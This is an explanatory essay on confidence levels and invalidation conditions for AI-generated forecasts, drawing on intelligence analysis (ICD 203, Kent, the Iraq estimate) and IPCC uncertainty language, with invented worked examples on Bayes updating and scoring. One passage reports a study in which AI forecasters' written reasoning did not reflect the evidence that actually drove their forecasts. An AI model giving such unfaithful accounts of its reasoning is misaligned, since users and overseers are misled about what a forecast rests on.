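# Confidence levels and invalidation conditions shown with AI-generated forecasts and scenarios

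## What is shown beside a forecast, and why

AI systems now produce forecasts of elections, prices, wars and much else, and anyone who means to act on a forecast needs some idea of how far to trust it. Whoever presents the forecast can show two annotations beside it. A *confidence level* is a rating of how solid the basis for the forecast is. An *invalidation condition* is an observation, specified in advance, that would void the forecast or the reasoning behind it. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists were attaching confidence levels to their judgements years before people asked chatbots for forecasts, and much of the evidence on how readers interpret them comes from those two fields.

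Readers may misunderstand an accurate annotation, or understand it and still decide no better than before, so accuracy, understanding and better decisions each need their own evidence. A good decision here usually means *appropriate reliance*, that is, following advice when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

### An invented forecast

Suppose that in March an AI system puts out this line about a country's central bank: a 70% chance that the bank cuts its interest rate by the end of June; medium confidence; void if annual inflation exceeds 3% in both April and May. (Central banks tend to hold or raise rates when prices rise too fast, so high inflation makes a cut less probable.)

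The 70% is a *probability forecast*, a stated chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date. If the system had instead used a *verbal probability*, a word such as "likely" that stands for a range of numbers, readers would have to guess the range.

"Medium confidence" describes how well supported the 70% estimate is, and either can change without the other. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, give the example of an analyst who puts a candidate's chances at 50%, which could be based on a rigorous study showing an even race or on no research at all. They also describe a 2007 briefing in which Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President Bush that a reactor site in Syria was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he could report this only with low confidence because nobody had found the other parts of the programme.

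Much writing on AI uses "confidence" to mean probability. When *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a forecaster who "assigns 70% confidence to an outcome", the phrase means only that the forecaster gives the outcome a 70% probability. The instructions for AI forecasters in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) go further by ruling out "uncertain" as an answer and requiring the forecaster to express all its uncertainty through the probabilities. The rule is sensible for a scored contest, but it excludes a separate confidence level.

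### What one outcome can settle

If June ends without a cut, that alone doesn't show that a 70% forecast of a cut was wrong, because the forecast allowed a 30% chance of no cut. Baruch Fischhoff (2012) writes in *Communicating Uncertainty* that, for a single event, any probability other than 0% or 100% is "something of a hedge", because no outcome can invalidate it. The absence of a cut is a little evidence against the 70% forecast, though far from a refutation. It favours a rival forecast that gave a cut a 30% chance by seven to three.

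It is hard to hold a forecaster to account for a single probabilistic forecast. One remedy is to pool many forecasts and score them together. The other is to give each forecast an invalidation condition, a sign that its reasoning has failed, which readers can watch for before the deadline.

An invalidation condition such as "Void if the bank does not cut" would be useless as an early warning. It restates the outcome, so nobody could observe it until the forecast had expired.

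A better condition tests an assumption behind the forecast. Suppose the system gave a 70% chance of a rate cut because inflation had been falling and it projected a further fall. Two inflation readings above 3% would break that assumption. The bank might still cut rates for a reason that was not part of the forecast, such as the failure of a large lender in May. A "void" forecast can therefore still come true, but the 70% and the argument for it are no longer fit to use, and the user needs a new number.

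An *indicator* is a weaker, observable sign that should raise or lower the probability without settling the matter. One high reading in April would be an indicator, as would a cautious speech by the bank's governor. Planners call an indicator a *signpost* if they chose it to show that an assumption behind a plan or scenario is failing. A *scenario* is a described course of events, offered as possible but not necessarily the most likely. The difference between an indicator and a broken assumption is often one of degree, since a broken assumption changes the probability much more.

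### How far the condition moves the number

To calculate how far to revise the forecast, the system needs two more figures, which the line does not show. These are the probability of two readings above 3% if a cut is coming, say 10%, and the probability if no cut is coming, say 60%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, combines these with the original 70%.

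It is easiest to follow with counts. Imagine 1,000 springs like this one. In 700 of them the bank cuts, and the high readings turn up in 70 of those. In the other 300 it does not cut, and the high readings turn up in 180. Altogether the condition occurs in 250 springs, and only 70 of them end in a cut:

P(cut, given the high readings) = 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 0.28

The condition stays away in 750 springs, and 630 of those end in a cut:

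P(cut, given no such readings) = 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.12) = 0.84

Seeing the condition lowers the forecast from 70% to 28%. Not seeing it raises the forecast to 84%, which people tend to forget. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average to the original 70%: 0.25 × 0.28 + 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.70. This holds for any forecast and any evidence. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) gives the general rule that the expected value of the revised probability equals the present one. A forecaster who expects to be at 75% next month ought to be at 75% now. So if bad news would lower the number, its absence has to raise it. A display that still shows 70% in late June, after two mild inflation figures, is out of date.

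The invented line "70%, void if inflation exceeds 3%" is ambiguous. Some readers will take it to mean a 70% chance of a cut if inflation stays at or below 3%, which makes the overall chance 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.28, or about 60%. The wording has to make clear whether 70% is that conditional chance or the overall one, since the two readings put the overall chance about ten percentage points apart.

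In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used the averaging rule as one of ten tests of whether AI forecasts are consistent. They asked a model separately for the chance of an event, the chance of a piece of evidence, and the chance of the event with and without that evidence, then checked whether the answers followed the rule. Models with more consistent answers also tended to forecast more accurately, though some of the ten tests predicted accuracy far better than others.

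Those models are now old. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) ran a similar check on seven recent ones, using short sets of records instead of live news. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the figure implied by their own conditional answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a user who asks for all four numbers gets a rough warning of error before anyone knows the outcome.

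Updating a forecast as evidence arrives is harder. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, found that models of that period tended to drift further towards their initial beliefs, in event forecasting among other tasks. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models adjusted too little after a news item. More recent experiments by Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, suggest a remedy. Models broke Bayes' rule when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, but came close to the correct result when they could reason and run code. In the forecasting method *LEAP* (2026), the model judges how well each piece of evidence fits, and an explicit formula calculates the update.

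The 10% and the 60% are judgements that none of this checks, and any error in them will carry through to the answer even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Confidence as expected movement

Friedman and Zeckhauser separate three things that a label such as "medium confidence" can cover: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how much the estimate would respond to new information. The last is the easiest to define. Their earlier article, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014), applies it to the hunt for Osama bin Laden, using three imaginary reports to President Obama. Each report puts the chance that bin Laden is in the suspected compound at 70%, but the reports differ in what that estimate might be a month later. In each report, the possible later estimates, weighted by their probability, must average 70%.

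| Where the estimate may stand in a month | Average movement, up or down |
|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally probable | about 7 points |
| 0% (a 5% chance), 50% (a 20% chance) or 80% (a 75% chance) | 15 points |
| 0% (a 15% chance), 100% (a 35% chance) or still 70% (a 50% chance) | 21 points |

A president who gets the report in the top row gains little by waiting, but for one who gets the report in the bottom row, a month's delay may settle the question. The rate-cut forecast has the same average movement as the bottom row, 21 points, because it has a 25% chance of falling 42 points and a 75% chance of rising 14. By this measure, "medium" confidence seems too high, at least for a user who could postpone the decision until the inflation figures are out.

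The confidence level suggests roughly how much the forecast number may change before the deadline, and the invalidation condition names something that would cause such a change. That is the best argument for showing them together, because a reader who sees only "medium confidence" knows that the forecast may change but not what to watch for.

"Confidence" can also refer to the strength of the evidence behind a forecast, as well as how much the forecast is expected to move. Friedman and Zeckhauser mention the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Confidence in any estimate is low in the first sense, because the estimate rests heavily on speculation, but high in the second, because further study is unlikely to change it much in the time available. Expected movement matters to someone deciding whether to wait, while evidence matters to someone who has to justify an action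 to others. By Hayden's account, that need for evidence was why Bush did not strike the Syrian site. A one-word label can serve both purposes only if its publishers state which meaning they intend.

### Scoring many forecasts

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Here is an invented record of 80 forecasts by one system.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
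|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The system is perfectly calibrated at 10% and 30% but overconfident by ten points at 70% and 90%. A user who sees this record could treat its next 70% forecast as about 60%, though twenty forecasts per row is little evidence for that adjustment.

The *Brier score* turns such a record into one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives this usual form, in which 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The 70% forecast scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bank cuts and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. *Calibration in Context* (2026) instead sums over all the possible outcomes, which doubles both figures, so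 scores from different studies may not be directly comparable.

Because the score squares the error, forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and states 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 90% while believing 70% raises the expected score to 0.25, the same as answering 50% to every question.

The 80 forecasts in the table have an average score of 0.18, made up of three parts: 0.005 for miscalibration, minus 0.0725 for sorting events into more and less probable ones, plus 0.2475 for the inherent difficulty of the set. Overall, 45% of the events happened. A system that answered 45% every time would be perfectly calibrated here but would score a poor 0.2475, because it would not separate more probable events from less probable ones. Confidence labels can be tested in a similar way for *discrimination*,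 which is whether they separate right answers from wrong ones. The labels are useless if answers marked "high confidence" are right no more often than answers marked "low".

It also takes many questions for scores to separate skill from luck. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) calculated that on questions with probabilities near 50%, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off still has a 16% chance of outscoring a perfect one over 100 questions. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%.

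### The case for showing both

Forecasts should state numbers and define events partly so that they can be scored. Fischhoff uses the avian flu alarm of 2005 to show what can happen when the numbers are left out. In a survey that October, most of the public health experts put the chance of efficient human-to-human spread within three years at around 10%. He didn't find that figure anywhere in the extensive press coverage. When no pandemic came, readers who thought the experts had meant something like 70% could call them alarmist, and the experts had no published number to defend themselves with.

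The invalidation condition gives users a reason to revise at a particular moment. In the rate-cut example, a user who stays at 70% until June expects a Brier score of 0.21, while one who moves to 28% or 84% when the inflation figures arrive expects about 0.15 (lower is better). *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a CIA handbook on errors of judgement, likewise advises analysts in its chapter *Improving Intelligence Analysis* to ask what would change their minds and then look for it. US intelligence standards call for likelihood, confidence and indicators, and some AI trading agents must state what would invalidate their plan.

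Fixing the condition in advance also stops forecasters from rescuing a failed view afterwards. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that when experts' conditional forecasts failed, they argued that they had been almost right because the predicted outcome had nearly happened. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* observes that critics who know how events turned out overrate how well they would have done themselves. A dated record of the probability, the confidence and the condition protects both users and forecasters from these distortions. It works only if it keeps forecasts whose invalidation condition has occurred, because forecasters could otherwise choose conditions that remove their failures from the record.

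Fischhoff argues that experts have a duty to say how sound their knowledge is. Expert knowledge, he writes, has little practical value unless its recipients know this, and it can do harm, either by inspiring unearned confidence or by sounding so hesitant that bolder and worse claims displace it. Decision-makers who aren't told have to guess, and if they guess wrong, the expert has failed them. A stated confidence level also needs a track record, because the number alone doesn't show whether it is reliable. Fischhoff contrasts the foreign policy experts Tetlock studied, who were generally overconfident, with American rain forecasters. When those forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained 70% of the time.

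Fischhoff's essay is about human experts in institutions that can reward or punish them. When an AI system makes the forecast, the duty has to fall on the people who build the system and present its output to users. Fischhoff argues directly only for stating uncertainty and its sources, but he wants decision-makers to know those sources so that they can guard against weak points. Stating an invalidation condition is a practical way to identify a weak point for them.

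### Worries

The oldest objection to showing a numerical probability is false precision, because "70%" looks like a measurement. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that users trust calibrated-looking numbers more than the systems behind them deserve, and the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that fluent explanations can mask poor calibration. Fischhoff replies that most people like explicit numbers, can understand their main message, and misread words more often. He has the stronger argument on whether to use numbers or words, but he does not address whether the numbers themselves are reliable.

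An invalidation condition can look more precise than it is. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports an experiment that removed influential evidence from the material available to AI forecasters. In 23% of the cases where this changed the forecast substantially, the written reasoning did not change to match. A forecast may therefore come with a condition about inflation when it actually depends on something else.

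The invented line already has a probability, a deadline, a confidence level, a threshold and two months to watch, and a page with twenty such lines would overload most readers. Friedman and Zeckhauser think that an estimate and its responsiveness fit into a concise paragraph. That is reasonable for a president with one decision to make, but less reasonable for a dashboard.

The most serious problem in practice may be that nobody checks the invalidation condition. If no person or program is assigned to read the April and May inflation figures, the condition is useless. It can even mislead, because a user who hears nothing may assume that it hasn't been met. Raising the forecast from 70% to 84% when no warning came assumed that someone had checked the figures and found them low, so if nobody did, the forecast should still be 70%.

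## US intelligence reports: likelihood, confidence and indicators

American intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive covers every part of the invented rate-cut forecast: a probability, a separate statement of confidence, and signs that would change the view. It is the fullest official version of the practice, and researchers have tested parts of it on the people who write and read intelligence.

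### What the directive requires

Analysts who express a likelihood must choose from one of two sets of words, and each word stands for a range of percentages.

| Range | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
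| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The likelihood terms are coarse. "Likely" covers probabilities from 55% to 80%, so a forecast could rise from 57% to 78% and still be called "likely". The wording would change for the rate-cut forecast, which would start as "likely" (70%) and become "unlikely" (28%) or "very likely" (84%) depending on the inflation figures.

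The directive also asks analysts to state their confidence in the basis for a judgement. That confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. Reports should explain what causes the uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and how far the judgement depends on assumptions. The directive doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence or require analysts to use those labels, but analysts who do use them must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

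Three of its standards call for indicators. Under the standard on uncertainty, analysts should, "as appropriate", identify indicators that would change how uncertain a major judgement is. Under the standard on assumptions, they should identify indicators that would change the judgement itself, and under the standard on alternatives, indicators that would make a rival explanation or outcome more or less likely.

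The standard on assumptions comes closest to an invalidation condition, because it also requires analysts to state any assumption the argument depends on and to explain what follows if it is wrong. An analyst who followed it fully would write something close to the inflation condition on the rate-cut forecast, but the directive does not require a threshold, a date or a person to monitor it. Another standard requires analysts to explain how a judgement differs from earlier published ones, so readers may learn later that an indicator has appeared if the agency returns to the subject.

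ODNI has amended the directive twice since 2015 without changing any of this. One amendment changed the role of the ombuds, the official who handles analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure. (Its printed date, 21 January 2022, must be an error, since the text cites a memorandum from that August.) The other requires annual training in the standards. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2023) found that new analysts at four military organisations had received no such training during the pandemic. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive in July 2026. However, Myre (2026), in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, reports critics' complaint that the president is dismantling much of what the agencies built after the attacks of September 2001.

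### How the rule arose

The idea of assigning fixed odds to words of likelihood goes back to Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on national estimates in the 1950s and 1960s. In a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability", Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds that meant. Kent had in mind 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%.

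Kent proposed five terms, each with a numerical range: "almost certain" (93%, ± 6 points), "probable" (75%, ± 12), "chances about even" (50%, ± 10), "probably not" (30%, ± 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, ± 5). In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) point out that these ranges leave gaps (no term covers 15%, for instance) and were not based on any research on readers.

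Kent's essay dealt only with likelihood. A National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI (2024), with information up to April 2019, traces the messier history of confidence levels. In the 1950s "confidence" mostly meant the margin of error around a number, such as a figure for Soviet production. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving each judgement a percentage for its probability and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources. This was close to the modern design, but the agency soon dropped it. By the early 2000s national estimates often stated confidence levels without saying what they meant.

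The October 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was still working on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and had stepped up some of that work. The United States invaded five months later and searched for the weapons but didn't find them. Friedman and Zeckhauser show that "high confidence" was ambiguous. It could have meant that the judgement was 90% likely to be true, or that the chance was nearer 60% and most analysts agreed it was more likely than not, and hardly anyone asked at the time which was meant.

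The evidence was largely circumstantial, and analysts interpreted it in light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. State Department analysts disputed a central claim, that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to build uranium centrifuges. Michael Morell, a former head of analysis at the CIA, later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask themselves rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion. *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* (Broniatowski, 2019) recounts the Senate's criticism that the estimate did not explain the details of the reporting behind it.

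Congress responded in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which requires reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly express "uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The first version of Directive 203, issued in 2007, required analysts to state their level of confidence, explain the basis for it, and identify indicators that would change it or prompt a revision. It did not define confidence. Most agencies settled on three levels but disagreed about the criteria for each. All of them considered mainly the quality of the sources, while some also considered assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

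After senior readers complained, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts in 2013 to put probability and confidence in separate statements in the most prominent reports. The 2015 directive extended this to every agency. The paper that ODNI released concludes that the confusion continued, and cites a series of new guidance notes that individual agencies issued as late as December 2018. It offers four options: reinforce confidence levels, refine them, replace them or do nothing. ODNI has not changed the directive's text.

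### A sentence that invites the error

An analyst who writes "We have high confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia" means that the chance is between 55% and 80% and that the evidence is good. A hurried reader will merge "high confidence" with "probably" and estimate the chance at about 90%. If the analyst writes "low confidence" instead, the same reader may estimate 40%, although the stated range is the same. Ordinary speech encourages this confusion. In an example from Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a fan who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl means that a win is very likely.

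Under the directive, the analyst has to state that Sylvania will probably invade, then give the confidence level and the reasons for it in a separate sentence. This is an improvement, but the ban on combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence still allows "We have high confidence that Sylvania will invade." That sentence contains no likelihood term, so the reader has to guess the odds from the confidence level. The 2002 judgement on Iraq had the same form. Only the directive's general requirement to state a likelihood would rule out such a sentence.

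Specialists disagree about which combinations of likelihood and confidence make sense. The university paper calls it nonsensical to say that an invasion is almost certain while giving that judgement low confidence. Yet Hayden's briefing to Bush on the Syrian reactor came close to doing this. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the more everyday example of a doctor who can tell a patient, before running any tests, that a disease is very unlikely simply because it is rare.

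The disagreement goes away once "confidence" is defined. If it means the strength of the evidence about this particular case, a forecast can be near-certain with low confidence. If it means how far the estimate may move, the combination is close to impossible, because an estimate near 100% will move little on average. Suppose new information will settle a question completely. A 70% forecast then has a 70% chance of rising 30 points and a 30% chance of falling 70, an average movement of 42 points. For a 97% forecast, the average is less than 6 points.

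### What readers do with the words

*Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments on whether people confuse confidence with likelihood. The experiments had 481 and 624 participants, and the first included 41 intelligence analysts. Confidence labels shifted the middle of the range of probabilities that participants thought plausible more than they changed its width. If participants had understood "low confidence" as analysts intend it, the label would have widened the range and left the middle roughly where it was. Both analysts and lay people made this mistake.

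Participants also translated "likely" and "unlikely" into a best estimate, a lower bound and an upper bound, with short tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the lay participants gave incoherent answers, such as a best estimate outside their own bounds. Most people in both groups found numbers more informative than words. Most lay participants also preferred numbers, but the analysts were split about evenly. The figures for analysts are rough because the study included only 41 of them.

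Readers do much better when the writer explains what the confidence level refers to. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 officers and officials at the National War College three short scenarios, including one about a proposed raid to free five hostages. In that scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in the compound at either 60% or 75%. The text then said whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether their assessment could change substantially with further investigation. The researchers varied each of these at random.

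All of them influenced the answers, though the effect of reliable evidence on support for acting narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Whether the assessment could change mattered most when participants considered gathering more information first. The table shows their average support for delay across the three scenarios on a seven-point scale.

| | Assessment could change | Assessment would not change |
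|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts largely agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Support for waiting fell clearly when the analysts agreed and expected to learn nothing more, but stayed high when they disagreed, even if they expected to learn nothing more.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made forecasts about politics in 2016 and rated each one for the same three qualities. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences between the ratings varied systematically from question to question. When forecasting whether Hillary Clinton would become president, participants tended to report unusually good evidence and little chance of changing their minds, but also unusually wide room for reasonable disagreement. An analyst would find it hard to choose a single label of high, moderate or low confidence for that forecast.

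These results are compatible with Irwin and Mandel's, because the War College participants read full sentences about evidence, disagreement and possible change, while Irwin and Mandel's participants read one-word labels. The most likely explanation is that people can use the information but cannot recover it from the label. Both War College results show that participants used what they read, but not that they decided well. The hostage scenario tested confidence but not indicators, because participants read that the assessment might change but not what observation would change it.

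The likelihood words also have problems. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Each participant saw three charts with lines joining 12 people to an insurgent group, and estimated how likely each person was to belong to it. One chart labelled the lines with probability words. The other two used darker or thicker lines. The words came from the official British scale, except "roughly even chance", which is American.

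| Term | Middle of the official range | Median reading |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 2.5% | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 15% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 45% | 60% |
| Roughly even chance | 50% | 50% |
| Likely | 65% | 70% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 97.5% | 95% |

Most of the medians are close to the official figures, but the one for "remote chance" is much too high. The typical participant took the phrase to be three times as probable as "highly unlikely", when it should be the lowest step on the scale. The American scale uses "remote" for 1–5%. The participants were not native English speakers, which may explain part of this, but allied agencies routinely share reports in English.

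Medians also don't show how much individual estimates differed. The gap between the highest and lowest estimate averaged 64 percentage points for a given word, 56 for darkness and 53 for thickness, but these differences were not significant. Participants who saw the same word twice gave the same estimate 84% of the time, compared with 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness, though only the difference between words and thickness was statistically significant. Words scored 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72 on a measure where 1 means that estimates rise exactly in step with the intended probability.

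The official words did only slightly better than unlabelled shades of grey, even though nobody had told the participants what a dark or thick line meant. A legend would probably help people interpret the lines. It is less clear that one would help with the words, because Dhami and colleagues cite earlier research in which people given an official definition of a probability word kept to their own.

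Mandel and Irwin (2023) tested plain numbers, which the earlier study did not, with 1,202 participants. Numbers, alone or beside the words, brought readers closer to the intended meaning than words alone and helped them tell low probabilities from high ones. Directive 203 requires the words but doesn't require analysts to print the percentages beside them, and this looks like the easiest part of the directive to fix.

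### Is a confidence level redundant?

Some decision theorists would drop the confidence level. Standard expected-utility theory ranks choices by how good their outcomes are on average, and it treats a 60% chance the same whether it comes from years of data or from a hunch, provided it is the best estimate available. Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that most decision theorists regard a preference for well-documented odds as a mistake. If an agency is calibrated, its probability already reflects how thin the evidence is, so a reader who lowers 60% to 50% on seeing "low confidence" counts the same weakness twice. Irwin and Mandel's participants treated the labels in a similar way.

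The reply is that this holds only for someone who must act now or not at all. A decision-maker who can wait needs to know how much the probability could change in the meantime.

Both positions can be tested on the hostage raid, using invented payoffs. A raid has a payoff of +100 if the hostages are in the compound and −100 if they are not, since soldiers may die for nothing. Calling it off has a payoff of 0, so a raid makes sense if the chance that the hostages are there is above 50%. Waiting a week for more surveillance lowers the payoff by 10, because the rebels may move the hostages. Analysts put the chance at 60%, so the expected payoff of an immediate raid is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.

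| Where the 60% may stand in a week | Raid now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Still 60% | 20 | 10 |
| 55% or 65%, equally probable | 20 | 10 |
| 30% or 90%, equally probable | 20 | 30 |

In the bottom row, the commander calls off the raid if the estimate falls to 30% and launches it if the estimate rises to 90%, which makes the raid worth 80. The average is 40, so waiting is worth 30 after subtracting 10 for the delay. The same 60% and the same payoffs therefore lead to opposite decisions, and the commander can't choose correctly from the 60% alone. If waiting were impossible, the right-hand column would disappear, all three rows would be identical, and the decision theorists would be right that only the probability matters.

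In the middle row, the estimate will certainly change, but it will stay above 50% either way. The commander would launch the raid regardless, so waiting a week has no benefit. Telling users that an estimate may change is useful only if it could cross the threshold for changing their decision. That threshold depends on their payoffs, which analysts may not know.

A strict decision theorist can accept all of this, because the extra information consists of more probabilities, such as equal chances that the estimate will be 30% or 90% next week. A forecast needs to include what the estimate might change to and what would cause the change, and neither a single figure nor the label "moderate confidence" provides this.

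The prospect of learning more shaped two presidential decisions, according to Friedman and Zeckhauser, whose reconstruction draws partly on the memoirs of people involved. When officials told President Obama in autumn 2010 that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Obama asked for more intelligence. By the following spring, officials had run out of practical ways to get it, and each week raised the risk that the occupants would notice the surveillance or leave. Analysts still disagreed widely about whether bin Laden was there, with one estimate at 95% and another at 60%, but there was now little prospect of learning more, and Obama ordered the raid. President Bush, by contrast, held off on striking a Syrian reactor because there was more to find out and waiting carried little risk, as the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon.

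The War College participants mostly followed the same logic, but some still wanted to delay when the analysts disagreed and expected to learn nothing. Under the payoffs in the table, that delay brings a loss and no benefit. It would be reasonable if these participants didn't believe the analysts would learn nothing, because they thought the analysts might still persuade one another. They may also have wanted a decision they could defend in public, which is a real concern for an official but isn't included in the payoffs.

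The argument that confidence levels are redundant also assumes calibrated probabilities, which officials don't supply. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and especially prone to judge false statements true. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Without such correction, a confidence level could help readers decide which probabilities to distrust.

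Confidence labels are useful only if they vary enough to separate good judgements from bad. The paper that ODNI released finds that years of revised guidance have not demonstrated that they do, and that most reports seem to default to "moderate".

The official reviews are not designed to check whether a report's judgements came true. As van Gelder describes the scoring guide, reviewers award up to three points for how well a report meets each standard except accuracy. For accuracy, they give no points and only mark a judgement as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned. Some participants in a trial of the guide thought it encouraged box-ticking.

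## Climate assessments: how readers take official uncertainty terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, grades its findings on two scales. The likelihood scale uses words tied to percentages, much like the US directive, and the confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Researchers have tested the likelihood words on the public in two dozen countries, and these tests are the best evidence of how ordinary readers interpret official probability terms.

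### The two scales

The rules come from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, a four-page document that sets these likelihood terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
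| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges for climate terms overlap, unlike those for US intelligence terms. A climate author can correctly call an outcome with a 95% chance either "very likely" or "likely". The two vocabularies also use different terms for some probabilities. A 60% chance is "likely" to a US intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate author.

Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. When they can't estimate a probability, they have to use the second scale to describe the evidence. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence is highest when the evidence is robust and the agreement is high. No formula sets the confidence level for the combinations in between, and the note allows different levels for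 the same pair of ratings. If the evidence is limited and the agreement is low, authors report only those two ratings, without a confidence level.

Authors must also write a "traceable account" in the chapter of the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. For the least understood quantities, they should explain the governing factors and "key indicators". Where a finding is sensitive to an assumption, they should also rate their confidence in that assumption. This is the closest the note comes to an invalidation condition, but it has no instruction to name an observation that would invalidate a finding.

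Findings that depend on other findings get separate ratings because their probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose an ice sheet has a 10% chance of collapsing this century, and a collapse would flood a certain port with 95% probability. "Very likely" correctly describes the flood if the ice sheet collapses, but the chance of a flood by that route is only 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5%, so a reader who overlooks the condition will overestimate it tenfold.

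### One finding decoded

According to ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019), the IPCC's fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, found that 1983 to 2012 was very likely the hottest 30-year period of the last 800 years in the Northern Hemisphere (high confidence), and likely the hottest of the last 1,400 years (medium confidence).

The first half gives a probability of at least 90%, based on solid evidence. The second half gives a lower probability, at least 66%, based on weaker evidence. It makes sense for the probability and the strength of the evidence to fall together, since there is less evidence about temperatures further back in time.

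It is harder to say how "medium confidence" should affect a reader's interpretation of the 66%. The note warns readers not to interpret confidence as a probability, which rules out lowering the figure to, say, 55%, but it does not explain how else to use the label. It is also unclear whether the note allows authors to pair a probability with medium confidence. One paragraph lets them omit a confidence level of "high" or "very high" beside a probability, which implies that they may print a lower one. Another says they should have "high" or "very high" confidence before giving the likelihood of an event.

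### What the public reads

David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, has run the main experiments with colleagues. In the first, published in 2009, 223 volunteers from a university community read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and assigned a number to each probability term. Their numbers differed significantly from the official ranges, even when they could consult the guidelines. A second experiment, in 2012, found the same pattern in a nationally representative sample of Americans. Individual answers varied widely and correlated with people's ideology and their beliefs about climate change.

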